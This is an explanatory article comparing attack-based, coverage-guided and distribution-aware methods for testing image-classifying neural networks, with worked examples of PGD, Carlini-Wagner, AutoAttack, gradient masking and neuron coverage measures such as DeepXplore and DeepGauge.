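# Comparing attack-based, coverage-guided and distribution-aware testing of deep neural networks

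## What the three kinds of testing search for

A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Training sets those numbers using labelled examples, such as thousands of pictures of handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct digit. Testers usually start by running the trained network on labelled pictures that were not used in training and counting its mistakes. This measures its accuracy only on data from the same source. A network can do very well on this test and still misclassify a digit after a slight change to its pixels.

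Researchers in machine learning and software engineering have written tools that construct inputs to make a network fail. Attack-based testing changes a picture in whichever direction makes the network do worse. Coverage-guided testing, an idea from ordinary software testing, tries to activate parts of the network that earlier tests left idle. Distribution-aware testing looks for errors among inputs that resemble the data. All three produce pictures that the network gets wrong. Published answers about which kind is best come mostly from small image classifiers, and they depend a good deal on what each author meant by "best".

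### Scores, seeds and norm balls

A network that classifies images of digits takes as its input x a list of pixel values, usually scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its output f(x) is a list of ten scores, one per digit. In most classifiers the last layer forces the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Suppose a picture of a 7 gets 0.55 for "7" and 0.40 for "1", so the predicted label is "7". If a small change to the picture moves 0.08 from the first score to the second, the label becomes "1".

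Such a search starts from a test seed, which is an original, correctly classified picture. It usually stays inside a norm ball, the set of all pictures within a fixed distance r of the seed. The distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm). With r = 0.1, each pixel can change by up to a tenth of the full range, and all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 picture can change at once.

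An adversarial example (AE) is a picture inside the ball that the network labels differently from the seed although its true label is the same. The change can come from an attacker or just as well from dirt on a lens. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that most papers require the network to classify the seed correctly and some don't, which can change the number of AEs counted before any search begins.

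### Nobody has labelled the generated picture

The definition of an AE refers to the true label of the new picture, which is hard to establish when testing a network. Any test needs an oracle, something that determines the correct output. Conventional software often has a specification that serves as the oracle, but a network has only its examples. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) points out that if there were an easy way to get the right answer for an arbitrary picture, nobody would need to train the network.

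One solution is to ask people, but this is slow and expensive. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 paid participants, with two people judging each failing picture. Each person named the class the picture showed or rejected it as showing none of the classes. DeepXplore, an early coverage-guided tool, instead runs several networks trained on the same data and treats a disagreement between them as a sign of error.

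By far the most common solution to the oracle problem is to stay close to the seed and assume that its label still holds. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says that a new input passes if it lies within some bound of a correctly labelled input and the network gives both the same label. The tester sets the bound, which depends on the problem. The rule takes few resources and is fully automatic, but Dunn and colleagues point out that tests this close to the seed can expose only one kind of fault, a failure to ignore small pixel changes. A network that tells castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy can pass all of these tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still counts the oracle problem among the major limitations of testing AI systems.

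### How close is close enough

If the ball is too large, it will contain pictures that show something else, and the "failures" on those pictures are correct answers. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual argument for a safe radius. It calls a dataset r-separated if any two pictures with different labels are at least 2r apart. Because of the factor of two, a picture within r of the seed is at least r from every picture in the dataset whose label differs from the seed's, so none of those is nearer to it than the seed is.

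Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each training picture to its nearest neighbour of another class in several standard datasets. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022), Huang, Zhao and colleagues, who ran one of the main comparisons of the three families, based their choice of radii on this separation between classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Half of that distance | Radius in the experiments of Huang and colleagues |
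|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | 0.212 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.03 |

Huang and colleagues also used 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.05 for CelebA (faces). All the radii in the table are smaller than the half-distance r, and the one for SVHN is closest to it. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) gives r as three to seven times the radius that robustness studies normally use. This looks like a mistake, because in Yang and colleagues' measurements those multiples apply to the whole gap between classes, which is 2r, so the real margin is half as big.

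The r-separation of a dataset is a fact about the images in it and does not directly show what a person would see in the space between them. Even for the images in SVHN, Yang and colleagues had to drop three of the 73,257 training examples, which were mislabelled duplicates or mostly noise, to get the figure of 0.094. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied the space between images on MNIST. They slightly rotated or shifted training digits of other classes and used the closest match as a guide for altering a starting digit. They then asked a group of people to label the altered digit, and counted a success if at least 70% agreed on a new label. With changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, the label changed for 21% of the digits altered automatically and 26% of those altered by hand. At 0.4, the figures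 were 37% and 88%.

A radius of 0.3 is well below the 0.37 that MNIST's separation would allow. So r-separation alone can't guarantee that the seed's label still applies, although Huang and colleagues write as if it could. Their radius of 0.1 leaves a much wider margin, and the assumption seems reasonable at that size.

### What each family optimises, and what it needs to see

The families differ in the quantity that guides the search, which determines how much of the network a tester must see. White-box access means complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. The tester can read the activation (output value) of every neuron and compute gradients, which measure how a score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Black-box access means sending inputs and looking at outputs. Carlini and colleagues distinguish several degrees of black-box access, depending on whether the number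 of queries is limited, whether the tester sees the scores or only the winning label, and whether the tester has the training data.

Attack-based methods maximise the loss, which grows as the network does worse on the true label. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient of the loss and moves the picture back whenever it leaves the allowed ball around the original. PGD needs white-box access, but only to obtain the gradients. Without access to gradients, an attacker can use a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most damaging changes, judging them by the network's outputs alone. Neither method requires information about what typical data look like.

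Coverage-guided methods maximise a measure of how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. The simplest is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and describes a common loop: the method picks a seed, alters it, runs the network, keeps the new input if coverage increased, and repeats until the budget runs out. Wrong predictions are a possible by-product of this loop, which relies on the assumption that exercising the network more thoroughly makes errors more likely to appear. Most of these methods need access to activations, and those that use gradient ascent also need gradients. Some measures also require the training data to establish each neuron's normal range. Black-box measures are based on how the tests spread over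 the possible outputs or over a learned summary of the inputs.

Distribution-aware methods keep the search close to the training data. They train a second network on the same data and use it to estimate how probable an input is (its density) or to generate new inputs. The aim is to avoid the effort that other tools waste on invalid tests, which fall outside the distribution the network under test learned from. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used such a model to check three earlier tools and judged 42% of their tests, on average, to be invalid. Distribution-aware methods therefore need the training data or a ready-made model of it, but they differ in how much access they need to the network under test. Dola and colleagues add density to the objective of an existing tool and maximize the sum by gradient ascent. Huang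 and colleagues' tool can work from the network's output scores, without gradients.

Some methods in this last family don't limit changes to a norm ball. Dunn and colleagues adjust features inside an image generator, such as an object's shape or colour, which can change many pixels by a large amount. They therefore can't use r-separation to justify the label. They rely instead on having requested a particular class from the generator and on keeping the change to its internal features small. In their earlier experiments, people agreed that the label was still correct in around 80% of cases.

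The borders between the families are not sharp. DeepXplore, for one, maximises wrong predictions and neuron coverage together.

### Why the number of failures does not settle it

Counting the adversarial examples (AEs) each tool finds is a poor way to compare testing tools. A network's scores change smoothly with the pixels, so an AE nearly always has many others close to it, and a tool can collect as many as it has time for. If one tool finds 1,000 AEs for a digit classifier, all by adding faint noise to the same image of a 7, it will easily outscore a tool that finds 40 AEs from 40 different seeds. Counting seeds instead of images solves this problem, but not the harder one that people test networks for different reasons.

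A security tester looks for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues express this as the highest loss that any permitted change can cause, averaged over the seeds. How often a failure would arise by chance does not matter, because an attacker will look for it. Their example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, but a directed search might find it at once. For this purpose, a good tool finds an adversarial example wherever one exists within the permitted radius, however odd the picture looks. A tool that finds none may simply be weak. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) consider tools that disturb individual pixels more relevant to security than to checking ordinary function, since a camera rarely produces such patterns unless it is broken.

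For a reliability engineer, the important errors are the ones that will occur in ordinary use. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) contrasts debug testing, which looks for as many bugs as possible, with operational testing, which uses a limited testing budget to find the bugs that users meet most often. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues cite a finding from conventional software that about a third of the bugs in some systems would each take 5,000 years of normal running to appear. A tool that found only those bugs could report a high count but would make almost no difference to users.

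The quantity of interest is then a weighted sum over small regions of the input space. Each region contributes the probability that the network classifies an input from that region correctly, weighted by the probability that an input falls there. The weights come from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system will receive in service. A realistic picture can have a low weight if it shows something that rarely turns up. An input that resembles the training data can also have a low weight because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, people tend to collect training sets with balanced classes, and classes are not balanced in the world. This is a real weakness of distribution-aware testing as a route to reliability, because the distribution it usually learns is that of the training data.

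A developer's third use for AEs is to add them to the training set with their correct labels and retrain the network. Their value then depends on how much they improve the network. Huang and colleagues argue that this varies among AEs, and that those the network misclassifies by a wide margin may improve it more. A thousand variants of one image of a 7 would presumably improve it little.

Here the oracle problem does more harm than a wrong count, because the network will learn a mistake from a picture whose true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. The network agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time on digits that the researchers had altered by hand within that limit. It kept giving the old label to pictures that people now read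 as a different digit.

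## Generating adversarial examples with gradient attacks

For a seed x with true label y, PGD searches the norm ball for the picture x′ with the largest loss L:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every pixel i

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD solves this problem about as well as any gradient-based method can. An exact solution can't be found for most deep networks, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball and PGD climbs whichever one it starts near. But when Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they found peaks that were far apart but almost equally high, so it made little difference which one PGD reached.

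A run of PGD goes like this:

1. Add a random amount between −r and r to each pixel of the seed.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient. This gives one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the signs of these numbers, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the picture back into the ball: if a pixel is now more than r from its value in the seed, set it to exactly r away. Also keep every pixel between 0 and 1.
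5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then restart from a new random point, and count the seed as broken if any restart ends in a wrong label.

Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line, where Π stands for the projection and ∇L for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇L(f(xᵗ), y) )

### Three pixels by hand

Take a picture with three pixels and a linear classifier that computes

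g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.8

and is correct when g is positive. The seed is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), so g = 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.25. Let r = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and leave out the random start for now.

The loss grows as g falls, so PGD lowers g by darkening pixels 1 and 3, which have positive weights, and brightening pixel 2. Each full step adds (−0.04, +0.04, −0.04) to the picture and lowers g by 0.04 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.14.

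| Step | Picture | g | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) | 0.25 | correct |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.44, 0.46) | 0.11 | correct |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48, 0.42) | −0.03 | wrong |
| 3, before projection | (0.48, 0.52, 0.38) | −0.17 | outside the ball |
| 3, after projection | (0.50, 0.50, 0.40) | −0.10 | wrong |

After the third step each pixel is 0.12 from the seed, and projection cuts this to 0.10. The total drop in g is then 0.10 × 3.5 = 0.35, to −0.10. Further steps change nothing, because the picture is already at the corner of the ball where g is lowest.

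The label flipped at step two, but PGD continued to the edge of the allowed perturbation range. If all three pixels change by the same amount, the picture reaches the boundary between the labels after a change of 0.25 / 3.5 ≈ 0.071 per pixel, so the final picture has changed 40% more than necessary.

Random noise does much worse. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the distances of the three pixels from their values in the worst corner, each between 0 and 0.2. Then g = −0.10 + 2u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, and the label is wrong only where 2u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃ is below 0.10. This region is a pyramid in the corner of the ball, with edges of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 along the three axes and a volume of 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 / 6 ≈ 0.000167. The ball is a cube of volume 0.2³ = 0.008, so uniform noise succeeds 1 time in 48, or about 2.1%.

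The advantage of PGD over random noise grows with the number of pixels. Suppose a linear classifier reads the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and gives every pixel a weight of size w. If each pixel can change by at most r, PGD can move the score by 784rw. Uniform random changes within the same limit mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 16rw, nearly fifty times less.

Ordinarily trained networks behave much like linear models under attack, although they aren't linear. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD runs on a small Fashion-MNIST classifier with r = 0.1. Most labels flipped at the first update, and the remaining steps raised the loss on pictures the network already misclassified. PGD with three restarts left the network wrong on all 10,000 test pictures, using at most 60 forward and backward passes per picture.

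PGD's examples take little compute to generate, and the network tends to misclassify them by a wide margin. They also tend to lie at or near the edge of the ball, because the signed step pushes each pixel outwards for as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. A tester who wants smaller changes can stop the search as soon as the label changes, as *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* did in its 2018 experiments.

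### Choosing the loss, the steps and the norm

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true label. An alternative is the margin, the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class. Attackers normally compute it on the logits, the raw scores before the last layer turns them into probabilities. The same difference between probabilities is called the prediction loss. The margin is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong, but a high cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction if there are more than two classes. With ten classes, for example, the network can still predict the true class when p is only 0.4, because the other nine classes share the remaining 0.6.

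The step size α and the number of steps should be chosen together, because their product limits how far a pixel can move. A random start can land in the corner of the ball opposite the worst one, so the number of steps times α has to be at least 2r to cross the whole ball. In the three-pixel example, that opposite corner is (0.7, 0.3, 0.6), where g = 0.60, and the next five steps give 0.46, 0.32, 0.18, 0.04 and −0.10. Three steps were more than enough from the seed, but a tester who stopped after three steps from this corner would record a failed attack.

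Mądry and colleagues' own settings didn't always allow this. On MNIST, with r = 0.3, they took 40 steps of 0.01, enough to move a pixel by 0.4 when the ball is 0.6 wide. They had trained the network to resist PGD, and report its accuracy under attack, which is the share of test pictures that it still classifies correctly after the search:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
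| None | 98.8% |
| One step of size r | 95.6% |
| 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row. Reporting only the 40-step attack with one start would miss more than a third of the failures that the longest search found. On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. Durgule's 20 steps of r/4 can cross the ball two and a half times.

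Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, unless the steps are extremely small. Extremely small steps don't give better final results, because the attack explores too little of the ball, while large steps jump over the peaks of the loss. They therefore consider the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

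The choice of norm affects what the change looks like. With the L∞ norm, every pixel can change by the full limit, so PGD takes the sign of the gradient and spreads faint noise over the whole picture. The L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, limits the combined change across all pixels, so PGD steps along the gradient itself and changes the most influential pixels most. In the three-pixel example, an L2 step changes pixel 1 four times as much as pixel 3.

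### FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the first of these attacks, computes one gradient at the seed and takes a single step of size r in the direction of its sign. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) derived it from the hypothesis that networks behave almost linearly near a typical input. If networks were exactly linear, no attack could beat FGSM, and on the three-pixel classifier it does reach the same corner as PGD. On a curved loss, the gradient at the seed can point the wrong way for most of the step. Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM as the only attack, because a network can learn to resist it while remaining vulnerable to other attacks.

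The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. It looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and has no fixed radius. In the L2 version from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the tester picks a wrong class t and minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( largest logit of any class other than t − logit of t, −κ )

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second falls as the score for class t rises relative to the other classes, and stops falling once t leads by κ. With κ = 0, moving past the decision boundary doesn't reduce the second term any further, while a larger κ makes the network misclassify the input with more confidence. The constant c balances the two terms, and the tester has to find a good value by trial and error, which makes the attack slower than PGD. A change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the attack needs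 no clipping.

For the three-pixel seed, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is 0.25 / √(2² + 1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.109, which gives the picture (0.505, 0.448, 0.476). The corner PGD finds is at an L2 distance of 0.173. Carlini-Wagner is therefore better for measuring how far a seed is from failure, and PGD for checking whether it fails within r.

Neither objective contains a term for how likely the picture is. In the three-pixel example, g describes only the classifier, and PGD would take the same steps whether (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) was a common picture or one that no camera had ever produced. Even a small change can produce an unlikely picture. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* measured how far Carlini-Wagner examples lie from the data manifold, the thin surface within pixel space that contains the realistic pictures, and found that the examples left it. One of its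 datasets, of letters in different fonts, had a known manifold, so that measurement didn't depend on a fitted model. The finding supports the criticism by Huang and colleagues that attacks spend the testing budget on errors that would rarely arise in use, although distance from a manifold is only indirect evidence about how often an error occurs.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of the choices from the previous section by running four attacks with fixed settings:

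- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. It starts with a step of 2r and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and goes back to the best picture so far.
- Auto-PGD with a rescaled margin loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the seed.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change, aimed at the same nine classes.
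- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the scores and uses up to 5,000 queries.

A seed counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published networks designed to be robust. For all but one network, they measured a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

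Researchers still treat AutoAttack as the standard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says that RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust networks, currently uses it, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for such benchmarks. Plain PGD remains common in smaller studies, including Durgule's, which leaves AutoAttack to future work.

*Adversarial Frontiers* criticizes the use of a fixed radius, and Durgule's results show why one radius can mislead. Under PGD at a radius of 0.1, a network trained to resist changes of that size kept 73.0% accuracy and another trained for 0.2 kept 75.3%, so a leaderboard at 0.1 would have ranked them as nearly equal. At 0.2, their accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) guards against this by running AutoAttack at several radii.

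Results also depend on how an attack is implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that inconsistencies between robustness tests can badly distort their results, and presents AttackBench, which ranks attack implementations by how well they reveal a network's worst case. For an ordinarily trained classifier, a correct PGD implementation with a few restarts will probably find nearly all the adversarial examples. There is much more reason to use AutoAttack when the network has some form of defence.

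### When an attack fails without an error message

When an attack finds no adversarial examples, the network may be robust or the attack may be broken. In a comparison of testing methods, a broken projected gradient descent (PGD) attack would also make the other methods look better than they are.

A gradient attack can miss adversarial examples simply because it takes too few steps. A more troublesome cause is gradient masking, where the network has adversarial examples nearby but its gradients don't lead to them. Suppose we multiply the three-pixel classifier's g by 1,000 and convert it to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ᵍ). Every label stays the same, but at the seed 1 − p is now about e⁻²⁵⁰, which the single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to 1 − p, so it is zero too. Its sign is also zero, so PGD started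 from the seed never moves.

Croce and Hein found the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients. AutoAttack's rescaled margin loss avoids this problem by dividing the margin by the difference between the highest logit and the average of the third- and fourth-highest, so multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. On another network, accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the rescaled margin attack.

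Masking also has causes that no change of loss will cure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of it and a way round each:

- The network contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the network normally in the forward direction and substitutes a smooth approximation on the way back.
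- The network changes its input or itself at random on each run, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- The computation is so deep that the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables and searches over those.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

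Most checks for a failed attack rely on the principle that a stronger attack must find at least as many adversarial examples as a weaker one. Athalye and colleagues list several checks, and Carlini and colleagues add others.

| Check | Result that points to a broken attack |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | The success rate rises, so the search had not finished |
| Try about ten random starts | The results change noticeably |
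| Compare PGD with FGSM | FGSM breaks more seeds |
| Increase r | The success rate stalls or falls, or stays below 100% with no limit on r |
| Sample 10,000 or more random points in the ball | Noise breaks a seed that PGD could not |
| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It breaks seeds that PGD could not |

Increasing the perturbation radius r is an especially clear test of an evaluation because the correct result at a large radius is known. If each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. No network can then do better than guessing, so an evaluation that reports high accuracy at that radius is wrong.

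Random sampling succeeds on average once in 48 tries against the rescaled three-pixel classifier, so a hundred samples have an 88% chance of finding an adversarial example. On a real picture, random noise is much weaker than a directed search, so finding no adversarial example this way is little evidence that none exists. An attack such as Square is a more informative check. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks seed by seed, since two attacks can have the same average and succeed on different pictures.

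These checks take little effort, but people still skip them. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined a defence called Sabre, whose published evaluation showed higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. That result alone was reason to doubt the evaluation before publication. The defence broke after one line of its code was corrected.

A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat these signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise to the network.

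A warning sign can also be ambiguous. On an MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein's gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.6%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.6%. Under the last check in the table, this gap suggests some masking. But it may also come from too few starts, because Auto-PGD with cross-entropy had only one in that experiment, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that extra starts lower accuracy on MNIST by two or three points.

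## Generating adversarial examples by raising neuron coverage

Coverage-guided testers record the outputs of a network's inner neurons and look for inputs that produce new ones, whereas PGD computes those outputs only to get the gradient of the loss. The idea of coverage comes from software testing, where code coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has run. Statement coverage, for instance, is the share of instructions that at least one test executes. A suite with 60% statement coverage can't reveal a bug in the other 40%, and some standards for critical software require 100%.

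A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage, because the program does the same multiplications and additions for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code behind each of their 15 networks. They proposed counting the neurons a test activates instead of the statements it executes, reasoning that each neuron tends to detect some feature, such as a nose or the colour red. If a network mistakes faces with red noses for cars, nobody will notice until a test activates both neurons, and a random test set probably contains no such faces.

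The analogy between neurons and program statements is loose. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) object in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that a neuron with a low output still passes that output on, whereas a statement that doesn't run has no effect on the result. The clown example also depends on two neurons at once, but neuron coverage counts them one at a time.

### Counting active neurons

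For a set of tests T and a threshold t, neuron coverage (NC) is

NC(T) = number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T / number of all neurons

The printed formula in *DeepXplore* counts a neuron as covered only if every test activates it, whereas the text defines coverage as activation by at least one test. Coverage computed with the printed formula would fall as tests were added.

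*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. For a single input, four of the six neurons have outputs above 0, so neuron coverage is 4/6, or 67%, at a threshold of 0. Only one output exceeds 0.75, so coverage falls to 1/6, or 17%, at that threshold. Because the same network and input produce both figures, a coverage figure can't be interpreted without its threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, the range they found in earlier work.

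They also rescale each layer's outputs before comparing them with the threshold, subtracting the lowest output and dividing by the range. Unless all the outputs are equal, the strongest neuron in a layer then scores 1 and the weakest 0, so every input activates at least one neuron per layer at any threshold below 1, however weakly the layer responds.

At a low threshold, NC saturates after a handful of tests. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%, and adds that failures remain to be found after that point. Once NC reaches 100%, no further input can raise it, so it can no longer guide testing. A high threshold delays saturation. With scaled outputs and a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three networks of Pei and colleagues. But some neurons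 may then be almost impossible to activate, which is why Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers when they measured how fast DeepXplore reaches 100% coverage on image networks. On MNIST, it took about seven seconds and nine seeds.

### Ranges, surprise and pairs of neurons

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single threshold with the range of outputs each neuron produces on the training data. Suppose a neuron's training outputs run from 0.2 to 1.2, and we divide this range into k = 5 sections, each 0.2 wide. Four tests produce outputs of 0.30, 0.35, 0.90 and 1.50.

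| Measure | What the tests have to reach | Result for this neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75, unscaled | An output above the threshold | 1 of 1 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 5 | Each section of the training range | 2 of 5 (0.2–0.4 and 0.8–1.0) |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs below 0.2 and above 1.2 | 1 of 2 |
| Strong-activation coverage | An output above 1.2 | 1 of 1 |

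A network's coverage is the fraction of its targets that the tests reach. Top-k neuron coverage, from the same work, counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

k-multisection coverage can't saturate quickly. Each test puts a neuron in at most one section, so a suite needs at least k tests to reach 100%. For the same reason, as *DeepGini* (2019) points out, almost all single tests get the same score, and the measure can't say which of two pictures is the better test. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, describe the general dilemma: a coarse criterion misses much of the network's decision logic, and a fine one demands huge numbers of inputs that mostly trigger the same logic. Their alternative traces the neurons that contributed most to each decision and counts new paths through the network.

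Full boundary coverage can be impossible in the many networks that use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If such a neuron's lowest training output is 0, no picture can push it lower, so the lower half of its boundary target is out of reach. Covering the upper half requires a higher output than the training data ever produced, which may pull the search towards invalid inputs. An output of 1.5 also counts the same as one of 150 if both exceed the training maximum.

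In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) measure how far an input departs from the training data. They record its activation trace, the list of all the neuron outputs it produces, and compare this with the traces of the training inputs. One version of the measure estimates the density of the training traces around the new one and takes the negative logarithm, so rarer traces score higher. The other finds the nearest training trace with the same predicted class as the input, at distance a, then measures the distance b from that training trace to the nearest one of another class, and defines surprise as a/b.

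Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets and measures the share of buckets that the tests reach. The tester has to set an upper limit on the range, because an input can be arbitrarily surprising but irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. Kim and colleagues want tests to be surprising, but not too surprising. This makes surprise coverage similar to distribution-aware testing, although it needs no second network.

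Other criteria concern how one neuron affects another. They adapt modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which avionics standards require for critical software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, when b = 1 and c = 5, the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4" is true for a = 5 and false for a = 2, so these two tests show the effect of the condition a > 3.

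Sun, Huang and colleagues define coverage over pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. Under sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover the pair (A, D) if A switches on or off between them, no other neuron in A's layer does, and D switches too. Three variants accept a large change in value in place of one or both switches.

The example in their paper also shows a weakness of sign-sign coverage, which can count a pair of neurons as covered even when the first didn't cause the second to switch. Neuron D computes 2A − 7B + C from three neurons in the layer before. Between the two inputs, A switches off, falling from 0.4 to 0, while B rises from 0 to 2 and C stays at 0. D falls from 0.8 to −14 and switches off, so (A, D) counts as covered. (B doesn't count as switching, because the definition treats a neuron at exactly 0 as on.) But only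 B's change pushes D below zero. Had B stayed at 0, D would have fallen only to 0 and remained on.

To generate tests for such criteria, Sun and colleagues use concolic testing, which combines real runs of the network with symbolic reasoning. Their tool, DeepConcolic, runs an input and records which neurons are on. As long as that pattern holds, a ReLU network is a linear function, so the tool can use linear programming to look for the nearest input that meets the next coverage target. This keeps changes small, which suits a search for adversarial examples. The method doesn't work for very large networks or those with smooth activation functions, so Sun and colleagues use gradients for those instead.

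### DeepXplore: coverage and disagreement together

DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It looks for a picture x that maximises

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the score that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The sum keeps most of the networks on the original label, the middle term pushes network j off it, and the last term activates an idle neuron. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. A run goes like this:

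1. Take a seed that all the networks assign to the same class c, and choose one network j at random.
2. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated yet.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels.
4. Adjust the gradient to satisfy a rule about realistic changes, and take a step. The lighting rule, for example, makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount.
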